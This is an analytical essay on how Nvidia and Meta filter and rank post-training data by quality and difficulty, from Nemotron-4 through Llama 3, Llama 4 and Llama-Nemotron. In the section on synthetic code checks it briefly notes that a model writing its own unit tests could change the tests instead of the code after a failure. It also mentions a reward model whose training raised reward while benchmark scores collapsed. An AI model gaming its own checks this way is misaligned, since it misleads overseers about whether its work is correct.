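### A quality cutoff can remove hard prompts

Filtering with a fixed cutoff requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which pairwise training doesn't guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that training on ratings guarantees this, because a predicted 4 refers to the same written standard for every prompt. This is a good reason to prefer reward models trained on ratings for filtering.

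But a score that is comparable across prompts also reflects how hard the prompts are. Nvidia had Mixtral answer both synthetic prompts and real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The answers to the synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average. Nvidia concluded that the real prompts were harder, since simple requests are easier to answer helpfully.

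If that is right, a cutoff on helpfulness removes a larger share of hard prompts than easy ones. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with scores averaging 3.3, and half are hard, averaging 2.8, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cutoff of 3 then keeps 73% of the easy examples and 34% of the hard ones, so about two-thirds of the filtered set is easy. These numbers are invented, and Nvidia doesn't report figures that would show the size of the actual effect.

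Discarding a bad answer to a hard prompt can still be the right choice. A team could keep the prompt by sampling more answers to it, or by setting a separate cutoff for each kind of prompt.

### Why Nvidia switched from a judge to a reward model

Nvidia used an LLM judge to rank the responses in its early preference data. It showed the judge each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the judge chose the same response both times. Nvidia later switched to the reward model because it was more accurate on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench that tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a merely good one. The reward model scored 0.87 and the judge scored 0.54, while guessing would score 0.50.

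The gap is large, but Nvidia doesn't name the judge, and 0.54 is low for an LLM. In the same report, three versions of GPT-4 score between 70% and 75% on Chat-Hard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 81%. The comparison supports replacing this particular judge, but it doesn't show that reward models rank better in general. Later that year, the Allen Institute still chose GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3.

The 0.54 accuracy may also not hold for the pairs that Nvidia kept. If the judge's two verdicts were independent and each was right 54% of the time, 58% of the consistent verdicts would be right. If all its errors came from favouring one position, every consistent verdict would be right, but Nvidia would have kept only 8% of pairs. Nvidia doesn't report tuning one model on each set of pairs, which would have compared the two rankers more directly.

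### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it treats a rejected answer the same way whether it is terrible or nearly as good as the chosen one. Nvidia found that DPO overfitted and could make the model "unlearn" good rejected answers. Nvidia's alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), also uses the gap between the answers' reward scores.

Let π be the model in training and π_ref the frozen model it started from. The model's own preference for the chosen answer y₊ over the rejected answer y₋ is

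a = β log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))

and the target from the reward model r* is

b = η (r*(x, y₊) − r*(x, y₋))

The constants β and η set the two scales, and Nvidia fixed η at 1. DPO minimizes −log σ(a), which keeps falling as a grows. RPO minimizes the distance between the probabilities σ(a) and σ(b):

σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)))

The slope of this loss with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), which is zero when a equals b. At the start of training, a is 0, so DPO pushes every pair apart with a strength of 0.5. RPO pushes with a strength of 0.45 if the reward gap is 3 and only 0.12 if it is 0.5. If a rises above b, RPO pushes it back down. Llama 2 used preference strength as a margin when training its reward model, whereas RPO uses it to train the chat model directly.

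Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO after DPO and reports scores at each stage:

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

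This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the RPO rounds also started from the DPO model, added more training, used nearly twice as many pairs with looser filtering, and gave less weight to an extra SFT loss on the chosen answers. Continuing DPO on the 300,000 pairs would have been a fairer comparison. Nvidia also built its synthetic instruction prompts from the templates published with IFEval, which could also have contributed to the jump on that benchmark.

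*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a later Nvidia study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), ran the controlled comparison on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, tuning them on the same pairs with different losses. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both labelled the pairs and judged the results. On held-out prompts from the training source, the 8-billion-parameter model beat its starting point 70.5% of the time with DPO and 69.1% with RPO, with 95% intervals of more than a point either way. On prompts from another benchmark, RPO led by 72.8% to 71.6%. At 70 billion parameters, DPO led on both sets, but each method was run only once. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly when well tuned.

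That is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from using the size of the gap, especially since the judge was the same model that supplied the gaps. But each pair compared the best of several answers with a random one. RPO might help more on data with many near-ties, where DPO does the most harm by treating all pairs equally.

### Does benchmark accuracy justify a data filter?

Nvidia's main published evidence for its reward model is its accuracy on RewardBench, which only compares answers to the same prompt. High accuracy therefore supports using the model to rank answers to a prompt, but is very little evidence for filtering data with a fixed score threshold.

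Even for ranking, the value of benchmark accuracy depends on how the rankings are used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most categories the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

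The RewardBench 2 paper also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from an early Tülu 3 model on seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Rejection sampling and choosing the better answer in a preference pair involve the same kind of selection, so this result is encouraging for both. But the reward models varied widely in quality, so the high correlation doesn't show that a difference of a few points between two good ones matters.

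The results were very different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model's average benchmark score was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent to good ones, based on Tülu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones, based on Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
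| Two based on Tülu, trained on unrelated prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine decent to good reward models, an extra 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to PPO results. The Llama-based ones had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, yet PPO with them barely improved the model. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same family as the model it trains. Nvidia's reward model met this condition, since Nvidia trained both models from its own base model. But the same study found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own family, so when Nvidia's reward model ranked answers from different generators, it may have favoured the Nemotron ones for reasons other than quality.

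Other studies have also found that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgments and have similar benchmark accuracy. Training a model against one steadily improved it, while training against the other raised its reward but made its benchmark scores collapse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests that accuracy can mislead because it counts every wrong ranking equally, although some are harmless or even useful in training. Weighting errors by their harm usually improved the correlation with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

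A data filter is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning, because the model can't keep adjusting its answers to exploit the scorer during training, but the filter's benefit still needs to be measured. In one HelpSteer2 experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 20,000 prompts from a model they had already tuned on human-ranked pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst answers to each prompt for another round of DPO. MT-Bench rose from 8.04 to 8.09, and the other changes were within the margins of error. Ranking by reward added little in this experiment, although the model may not have had much left to learn from DPO.

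On 136 prompts, human annotators preferred Nvidia's final chat model 28% of the time and GPT-4 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. This result reflects the whole recipe. Nvidia reports no run on a matched random subset, which would have isolated the effect of the SFT filter.

Outsiders can run that test with Nvidia's scorer, but not with Llama 2's, because Nvidia released the reward model, its training data and the prompts for generating synthetic data. The reward model needs 16 high-end GPUs, and Nvidia's page for *nemotron-4-340b-reward* now lists the hosted version as deprecated. But Nvidia has since released a reward model one-fifth the size that scores 94.1% on RewardBench, so the test now takes much less compute.

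## Llama 3: separate scores for quality and difficulty

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters. For its post-training data, Meta scored both the quality of answers and the difficulty of individual prompts, whereas for Llama 2 it had scored only quality. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model, and then ran SFT and DPO. Rejection sampling again supplied many of the SFT answers, and this time Meta reports K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, which was typically 10 to 30.

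Models wrote most of the SFT data, including over 2.7 million coding examples, so Meta had to clean it carefully. Meta used simple rules to deal with obvious faults, such as too many emojis or too many answers containing "I apologize". It then used models to label, score and prune the examples.

### From topic labels to deduplication

Meta first fine-tuned its 8-billion-parameter model to label each example with a broad topic, such as "mathematical reasoning", and a narrow one, such as "geometry and trigonometry". These labels aren't scores, but a team can use them to see which subjects a filter removes. In each round, Meta adjusted the mix of topics, quality and difficulty to improve its benchmark scores. It repeated some high-quality sources several times and cut back others.

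Next, Meta scored quality with a reward model and with Llama 3 as an LLM judge. Examples in the top quarter of reward model scores counted as high quality. The judge rated general English on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, apparently with one point for each, and code on a two-point scale for bugs and the user's intention. Only examples with full marks from the judge counted as high quality. Meta kept an example if it was high quality by either measure.

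Meta also scored difficulty in two ways. It used Llama 3 70B to list the intentions in each prompt, following a method called InsTag, and treated prompts with more intentions as more complex. It also used Llama 3 to rate the difficulty of each dialog on a three-point scale.

Finally, Meta removed near-duplicates. It grouped similar dialogs into clusters with RoBERTa, a small language model that turns text into vectors. Within each cluster, it sorted the dialogs by quality score × difficulty score and went down the list. It kept a dialog only if its cosine similarity to every dialog already kept was below a threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

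In this description, a low difficulty score never removes an example by itself. Difficulty helps determine the data mix and which of several similar dialogs is kept.

Taking the top quarter of reward model scores means comparing scores across prompts, but Meta again trained the reward model with a pairwise loss, which doesn't force scores for different prompts to be comparable. Rejection sampling probably makes the problem worse. Meta had already picked the highest-scoring of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, so much of the remaining variation in scores likely comes from the prompts. Taking the top quarter within each topic would have helped, and Meta had the topic labels to do it, but it doesn't say whether it did.

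### Keeping what either scorer approves

Meta reports "high disagreement rates" between the reward model and the judge but doesn't give them. It found that combining the two gave the best recall (the share of good examples kept) on an internal test set.

As a hypothetical example of the rule, suppose a pool has 1,000 examples, 400 of them good. The reward model approves 250, including 200 good ones, and the judge approves 300, including 240 good ones. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently.

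| Rule | Kept | Good ones kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model approves | 250 | 200 | 80% | 50% |
| Judge approves | 300 | 240 | 80% | 60% |
| Both approve | 125 | 120 | 96% | 30% |
| Either approves | 425 | 320 | 75% | 80% |
| Judge approves, plus a random quarter of the rest | 475 | 280 | 59% | 70% |

Requiring both approvals gives a small, clean set but loses 280 of the 400 good examples. Accepting either approval recovers 200 of those 280 but lets in 100 more bad ones.

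Meta's finding is weak evidence for the rule, as the last row shows. Adding a random quarter of the rejected examples also raises recall, from 60% to 70%, although a random choice contains no information about quality. Keeping every example that either scorer approves can never give lower recall than using one scorer alone, and keeping the whole pool would give 100%. To justify the rule, Meta would also have needed to report precision, or the benchmark scores of models trained on each set.

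The rule is still reasonable because each method may give high scores to good answers that the other underrates. The reward model has learned what annotators prefer overall, while the judge checks a short list of criteria. But the rule also keeps answers with faults that lower only one of the scores. A well-written answer with a factual error could lose a point from the judge for accuracy and still be kept because its reward score is in the top quarter.

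### InsTag: complexity as a count of intentions

The first difficulty measure comes from *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Alibaba. The team asked ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each prompt in public fine-tuning datasets, without giving it a fixed list of tags. This produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants such as "information retrieval" and "information_retrieval". The team dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, merged tags with different spellings or similar meanings, and combined tags that nearly always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". About 6,600 tags remained.

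A prompt's complexity is then its number of tags. A request for a product description in French, under 100 words, with the prices in a table, would get several tags, while "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" might get one or two. The count measures how many things a prompt asks for, which is only part of its difficulty.

To test whether complexity helps, Lu and colleagues drew ten sets of 6,000 examples from a pool of about 306,000. Every set covered all the tags in the pool, but the average number of tags per example ranged from 6.7 to 16.6. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on each set and had GPT-4 score the models' MT-Bench answers. Scores rose with the tag count overall, but the trend was unclear between sets with similar counts. The tag count therefore seems better at separating very simple prompts from very complex ones than at ranking prompts of similar complexity.

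All ten sets also beat a random set, which averaged about 4.5 tags per example. But a random set of this size covers only about 72% of the tags, so some of that gap may come from variety instead of complexity.

Meta replaced ChatGPT with Llama 3 70B as the tagger and doesn't say whether it cleaned up the tags afterwards. Without that step, a prompt could look more complex because the tagger used two names for the same intention.

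### DEITA and the trouble with direct ratings

The three-point difficulty rating and the idea of ranking by a product both go back to DEITA, a method for selecting small SFT datasets. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first observes that language models rate difficulty poorly when given one prompt at a time. Asked for a score from 1 to 10, ChatGPT gave an 8 to both "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" and a far more demanding version of the same request.

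Their solution was to have ChatGPT compare versions of one prompt:

1. They took 2,000 prompts and had ChatGPT make each one harder five times in a row, for example by adding constraints or reasoning steps.
2. ChatGPT then saw all six versions together, and ranked and scored them. The plain birthday prompt now got a 1, and the demanding version a 6.
3. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these scores, so that they could rate a large pool cheaply.

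They built a quality scorer in the same way, from answers that ChatGPT had improved step by step.

Liu and colleagues then compared ways of measuring complexity. They used each measure to pick the 6,000 highest-scoring examples from a pool of data, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on them. They did this with two pools. The stronger one had about 300,000 examples from the training sets of good open models, and the weaker one had 100,000 from older, more repetitive datasets. The table gives the MT-Bench scores.

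| Basis for choosing 6,000 examples | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Length of the prompt | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Number of InsTag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| ChatGPT's direct rating (50,000 candidates) | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| DEITA complexity score (50,000 candidates) | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| DEITA complexity score (whole pool) | 6.27 | 5.57 |

These results give limited support to the two measures Meta chose. InsTag beat random choice by 0.34 on the stronger pool, which combines the same datasets Lu and colleagues had used to develop their selection method. On the weaker pool, its lead was only 0.05. Direct rating did worse than random choice on both pools. Meta cites DEITA for its three-point rating, but the method it describes is closer to direct rating than to ranking several versions of a prompt. Llama 3 may well rate difficulty better than the ChatGPT of 2023,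 and a three-point scale requires fewer distinctions than a ten-point one, but Meta reports no test of whether these differences help.

These comparisons are also quite noisy. Lu and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.44 for their best model based on the original LLaMA. When Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples with the publicly released InsTag tagger, they got 6.09. That difference of 0.35 is larger than the reproduced model's lead of 0.25 over random choice.

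Meta's two measures don't quite fit its stated aim of prioritizing examples that are "more complex for the model", because they rate the text of a prompt or dialog without using the model's success rate. A prompt with eight simple requests gets a high tag count even if Llama 3 always handles it correctly.

### Ranking by quality times difficulty

DEITA multiplies the quality score by the complexity score, sorts the pool by the product and goes down the list, skipping examples too similar to those already chosen. Trained on 6,000 examples selected this way, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. Human raters preferred its answers on 34% of 100 prompts and those of the model trained on randomly selected examples on 23%, with ties on the rest. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance nearly one time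 in five.

Liu and colleagues used the product to pick 2% of a whole pool. Meta used it only to choose among similar dialogs in a cluster, where a bad ranking does less damage, though it can still favour the wrong dialog.

Suppose two users ask for help with the same database query. The first wants a syntax error fixed, and the answer is perfect. The second also wants the query to run fast on a large table, and the answer contains a mistake. With invented scores on three-point scales, the ranking works out as follows:

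| Dialog | Quality | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the syntax error | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fix the error and make the query fast | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The harder dialog ranks first, so if the two are similar enough, Meta's procedure keeps the flawed answer and deletes the perfect one. In general, a harder example with a weaker answer ranks above an easier one with a better answer whenever the ratio of their difficulty scores is greater than the ratio of their quality scores. Here the difficulty ratio is 3/1 and the quality ratio is 3/2. Even a difficulty of 2 would be enough, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

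The quality filter should remove many weak answers before this step. However, an answer with two points out of three fails the judge's test but can still pass on its reward score. Requiring full marks from the judge before multiplying would prevent the problem in this example, but it would also lose more hard prompts.

Meta also doesn't say which quality score it multiplies by difficulty. The judge's points would work, but raw reward scores would not, because pairwise training doesn't fix their zero point. Suppose a hard example has a reward score of 1 and a difficulty of 3, and an easy one has a reward score of 2 and a difficulty of 1. The hard example ranks first, with a product of 3 against 2. Subtracting 3 from every reward score would leave the training loss unchanged, but the products would become −6 and −1, and the easy example would rank first. Reward scores therefore have to be converted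 to a fixed positive scale before multiplying. DEITA avoids this problem because it trains its scorers on positive ratings.

The similarity threshold also matters. Liu and colleagues set theirs at 0.9 and tried values down to 0.8. (They call the measure a distance, but their rule keeps examples below the threshold, which makes sense only for a similarity.) Results stayed good across thresholds when they compared examples by the internal representations of the model they were about to train, but got much worse as the threshold changed when they used a general-purpose text encoder. Meta clustered its dialogs with RoBERTa, a general-purpose encoder. If it also used RoBERTa to measure similarity, its unpublished threshold could have had a large effect.

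### The code filter that removed hard prompts

Code gave Meta its clearest lesson about quality filters. Rejection-sampled answers to coding prompts usually mix code with explanation, and the code often can't run. A user may have asked for pseudocode, or for a change to a few lines of a much larger program. Meta therefore relied on a judge. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta kept only answers with both points. (These criteria differ from the bugs and user intention in its general description of the pruning steps. Meta doesn't explain the difference.)

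Benchmark scores fell, which Meta attributes mainly to the filter removing hard prompts at a disproportionate rate. A model fine-tuned on the filtered data gets less training on the problems where it needs training most. Meta observed in practice the side effect that a fixed quality cutoff could have had on Nvidia's synthetic dialogs.

Meta kept the same standard and revised the answers to some of the coding examples it had categorized as most challenging until the judge gave those answers full marks. According to Meta, the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best downstream performance.

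The explanation is plausible, but Meta doesn't name the benchmarks or say how far the scores fell, how many answers it revised, or how many examples the filter removed. Code benchmarks are small, so a small drop could be noise. On HumanEval, Meta's 95% confidence intervals for its pretrained models are about 7 points either way, and Meta notes that they understate the variation. The filter also reduced the amount of code data, which could itself have lowered the scores, and Meta reports no control run on a random subset of the same size.

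Revising an answer until a judge accepts it increases the risk of accepting a faulty answer, because the judge can make a mistake on each new version. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of faulty answers, independently each time, and none of the revisions fixes the fault. After five versions, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real revisions fix many faults, so the true rate should be much lower. But on the hardest prompts, revisions are most likely to fail and the judge is most likely to be wrong.

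Even with this risk, revising has a clear advantage over discarding, because it keeps the hard prompt.

### Scores for particular subjects

Meta checked executable synthetic code by running it, which is a better test than a judge's score. It generated about a million dialogs in which Llama 3 solved a programming problem, wrote unit tests for its solution and ran them. A parser and a linter also checked the solution for syntax errors and suspicious code. When a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Meta kept only the dialogs whose solutions eventually passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected.

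Meta introduced these checks after finding that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked data didn't help and could even make it worse. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, by contrast, improved a lot when they trained on data from a larger model. The checks added information that the model's own answers lacked, but they aren't fully independent of the model, because it wrote the tests and could change them instead of the code after a failure. A pass therefore shows that the code and the tests agree, but both can reflect the same misreading of the problem.

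In mathematics, Meta sampled several step-by-step solutions to a problem and kept those with the correct final answer. A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, such as two sign errors that cancel. Meta therefore trained an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution, and a step reward model, which scores each step, and used both to remove solutions with faulty reasoning. On harder problems, it used the step scores to guide a tree search, which explores several possible next steps and continues from the most promising. As with the revised coding answers, Meta used extra compute on hard prompts to get acceptable answers. Meta gives no figures for how much any of these filters helped.

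Meta used Llama 3's own answers to decide which questions it should be trained to decline. It took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write factual questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question without showing it the passage. Llama 3 then judged the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. This is close to measuring a pass rate, but the purpose was to choose the right response to train on, not to select prompts by difficulty.

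Meta filtered its preference data by how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. It trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better", the top two of four levels. Llama 2's reward model had done little better than chance on near-ties, so the discarded labels were probably noisy. Removing them makes sense for DPO, which treats a near-tie like any other pair. The choice is more debatable for the reward model, which often had to choose among similar answers during rejection sampling but had no training on close pairs. Meta reports no comparison of training with and without the weaker-preference pairs.

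Meta made an exception for tool use, where the model calls a search engine or runs code. It didn't use rejection sampling there because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks, a kind of negative result that teams rarely publish. Instead, annotators compared two candidate messages at each point in a dialog and edited one if both had serious problems. Meta doesn't explain why rejection sampling didn't help. Its reward model may have been weak in this area, since reasoning and tools together made up only 6% of the human comparisons. Or the annotators may have left little to improve, since they had already chosen or corrected every message.

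### What Meta didn't publish

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report how the final model performs without each of the pruning steps (the reward-model filter, the judge, the difficulty scores and the deduplication), or what share of the data each step removed. Meta did run ablations elsewhere in post-training and found, for example, that synthetic long-document examples should make up 0.1% of the SFT mix.

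Meta also hasn't published the internal test set behind the "either" rule. It doesn't say how large the set is, what mix of subjects it covers or who decided which examples were good. If another language model labelled the test set, agreement with the labels could partly reflect shared biases. Meta doesn't explain how it combined the tag count with the three-point rating.

Researchers outside Meta could fill some of these gaps. They can use Llama 3 itself as a judge and tagger, but they don't have Meta's reward model or its SFT data. Two experiments on a public dataset could test the least supported choices in the pipeline. The first would train one model on examples that either scorer approves and another on examples that both approve, with equal numbers of examples and the same mix of topics. The second would keep the quality filter fixed and choose among near-duplicates by quality alone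 in one run and by quality times difficulty in the other. Each run would need several seeds.

### Llama 4: removing easy data

Meta gave difficulty a much larger role in Llama 4. In April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. Post-training now consisted of light SFT, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. For SFT, Meta used Llama models as judges and "removed more than 50% of our data tagged as easy" (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025).

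Later accounts disagree about what that phrase means. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material, takes it to mean more than half of the easy examples. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, takes it to mean the easiest half of all the training examples. If judges had tagged 60% of the data as easy, removing just over half of the easy examples would cut the dataset by only about 30%, rather than by half.

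Meta's announcement says it pruned 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, "as opposed to 50% for smaller models", so it probably removed about half of all the SFT data for those models. The news item also describes the removed examples as the easiest "to predict", which would suggest a measure based on the model's own probabilities, but Meta mentions only tags from judges.

Meta says it made the cut because SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. This supports doing less SFT, but it doesn't show that the easy half was the right one to remove, because removing a random half would also have reduced SFT. Meta attributes the 95% cut for Behemoth to a need for "quality and efficiency" and doesn't say whether the removed examples were easy.

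During reinforcement learning, Meta selected harder prompts and reports a "step change in performance". It alternated between training Maverick and using the current model to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it measured difficulty by the model's own attempts, as other developers were doing by then, and made the prompts harder as training went on. These methods come closer to Llama 3's stated aim of finding what is hard for the model.

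The announcement gives no ablation for these changes. Meta changed the order of the training stages, the amount of SFT data and the choice of prompts together, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much removing easy data contributed. Meta has continued to combine SFT with reinforcement learning. According to the news site Verdict, it also added on-policy distillation for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026. In this method, a model generates answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them.

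## Llama-Nemotron and related 2025 models: removing problems the model already solves

For Llama 3, Meta rated difficulty by having a language model read each prompt. In several 2025 projects, Nvidia instead had a model attempt each problem and counted its successes. This method suits RLVR because every problem already comes with a way to check an answer, and a problem the model always solves gives GRPO no training signal. Nvidia used these counts to decide which problems to train on, in what order, and at which stage.

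### Answer checks in the SFT data

Nvidia built three Llama-Nemotron models from Llama 3.1 and 3.3: LN-Nano (8 billion parameters), LN-Super (49 billion) and LN-Ultra (253 billion). *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT dataset of 33 million examples, 97% of them mathematics and code. About 4 million include a reasoning trace, the long series of steps a model writes before its answer. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and Nvidia filtered the traces differently in each subject.

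| Subject | Filter | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | An LLM judge compares the final answer with the reference | Wrong steps that reach the right answer |
| Code | Checks of format and syntax | Programs that run but give wrong results |
| Science | Where there is no reference, the most common answer counts as correct | Mistakes that R1 makes consistently |
| General chat | A reward model chooses among several responses | Faults the reward model doesn't notice |

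The code filter is the weakest. Nvidia mentions only format and syntax checks for these traces, whereas Meta ran Llama 3's synthetic programs against unit tests.

The mathematics filter is stricter, but it can leave easy problems overrepresented in the data. R1 generated 16 solutions to each problem. If Nvidia kept every correct one, a problem that R1 solves 90% of the time would supply about 14 examples and one it solves 10% of the time would supply one or two, giving the easy problem roughly nine times the weight in SFT.

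Nvidia writes that it filtered the data for "quality, correctness, and complexity", but it describes no complexity score for SFT. Difficulty mainly affected the choice of sources. Nvidia left out a forum's middle-school section because its problems were too easy to help in early experiments. It also prompted Qwen2.5 models to write science questions at several difficulty levels, but it checked only the questions' format, not whether those written to be hard were hard for any model.

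Nvidia increased its code dataset from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, and performance kept improving. The largest gains came from first generating solutions to harder competition problems and then expanding to the full set of questions. Because the amount of data and its difficulty changed together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the harder problems.

### Removing what LN-Super already solves

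Nvidia trained only LN-Ultra, the largest Llama-Nemotron model, with reinforcement learning for reasoning. To prepare the data, it had LN-Super answer each question eight times and discarded questions with at least six correct answers, a pass rate of 75% or higher. Nvidia mentions no lower cutoff, so questions that LN-Super never solved apparently stayed in.

The need to avoid groups that are all correct or all wrong doesn't fully explain this cutoff. LN-Ultra trained on groups of 16 attempts, and only 1% of such groups would be uniform at a pass rate of 75%, rising to 12% at a pass rate of seven in eight. By this calculation, Nvidia discarded many questions that would have produced a gradient.

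A better argument for the cutoff is that LN-Ultra was stronger than LN-Super. After SFT, it scored 74.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for LN-Super, so it probably solved many of the discarded questions almost every time. Nvidia says it chose the cutoff so that training would challenge the model. It reports no run with another cutoff. The full training took about 140,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it would have been expensive.

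Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. A question with a true pass rate of 50% has a 14% chance of getting six or more correct answers, in which case Nvidia would discard it. One with a true pass rate of 85% has an 11% chance of getting five or fewer, in which case Nvidia would keep it.

### An early batch and a late batch

Nvidia used the same pass rates to order the remaining questions from easy to hard. It built each batch in four steps:

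1. It set a target pass rate, which was high for the first batches and fell during training.
2. It divided the places in the batch among the pass rates using a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the target.
3. It filled the places with questions at those pass rates, as far as enough were available.
4. It gave any remaining places to the pass rates with the most unused questions.

Nvidia doesn't publish the width of the curve or the targets. The following example assumes a standard deviation of 1/8, a target of 5/8 early in training and 1/8 late, and Nvidia's 72 questions per step. It rounds each number down, which leaves two places unfilled in each batch.

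| LN-Super's pass rate | Early batch | Late batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 41 | 0 |
| 4/8 | 24 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2/8 | 0 | 18 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 30 |
| 0/8 | 0 | 18 |
| Any, from the largest remaining supply | 2 | 2 |

Excluding the last row, the average pass rate is 56% in the early batch and 14% in the late one. If only 20 questions with a pass rate of 1/8 were left, the late batch would fill ten more places from the pass-rate group with the most questions left, regardless of difficulty.

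The order matters because LN-Ultra improves as it trains. At the start, it might fail all 16 attempts at many of the questions in the late batch, and those groups of attempts would be wasted. It should solve more of these questions by the time it reaches them. A random order puts some of the hard questions in the first batches and leaves some easy ones for the end, when the model may have already mastered them.

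Bercovich and colleagues plot training runs with and without the curriculum. They report that the curriculum made training more stable and reached higher accuracy, but they don't state the size of the gain or mention repeat runs. If both runs used the same questions, only the order changed, so the comparison avoids the main problem with tests of filters. The comparison doesn't show whether the bell curve works better than a simpler schedule, such as three stages of increasing difficulty.

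After SFT, LN-Ultra scored 66.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning raised its final score to 76.0%, above the 71.5% scored by its teacher, R1. Nvidia doesn't separate the effects of the cutoff and the curriculum. It later used a similar curriculum for Nemotron 3.

### CrossThink: one wrong answer makes a question hard

A single attempt by a small model can measure a question's difficulty with less compute. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, extended reinforcement learning from mathematics to subjects such as law and economics, where the questions had no difficulty labels. They had Qwen-2.5-7B answer the questions without worked examples and labelled those it got wrong as difficult. They then trained Qwen-2.5-32B on the full set and, separately, on the difficult questions alone.

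| Benchmark | All questions | Difficult questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.57 | 83.60 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.83 | 69.43 | 0.60 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.70 | 49.75 | 3.05 |
| AGIEval | 73.90 | 75.82 | 1.92 |
| SuperGPQA | 37.99 | 38.34 | 0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 82.40 | 84.00 | 1.60 |
| AMC23 | 67.50 | 75.00 | 7.50 |
| Average | 65.84 | 67.99 | 2.15 |

The filtered set scored higher on every benchmark, but half of the average gain comes from AMC23, a mathematics competition with 40 problems. Without AMC23, the average gain is 1.3 points. The 7.5-point gain on AMC23 amounts to three more correct answers, and each AMC23 score has a sampling error of about 7 points.

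The two runs started from the same model and used the same recipe for 650 steps, so they didn't differ in the number of updates. Akter and colleagues find the result notable because the model trained on "fewer but harder examples". However, with 128 questions per step, each run drew only 83,200 questions from a collection that originally held about 589,000. If the filter left more than 83,200, both runs could have seen the same number of different questions, and the smaller size of the filtered set would have made little difference to training.

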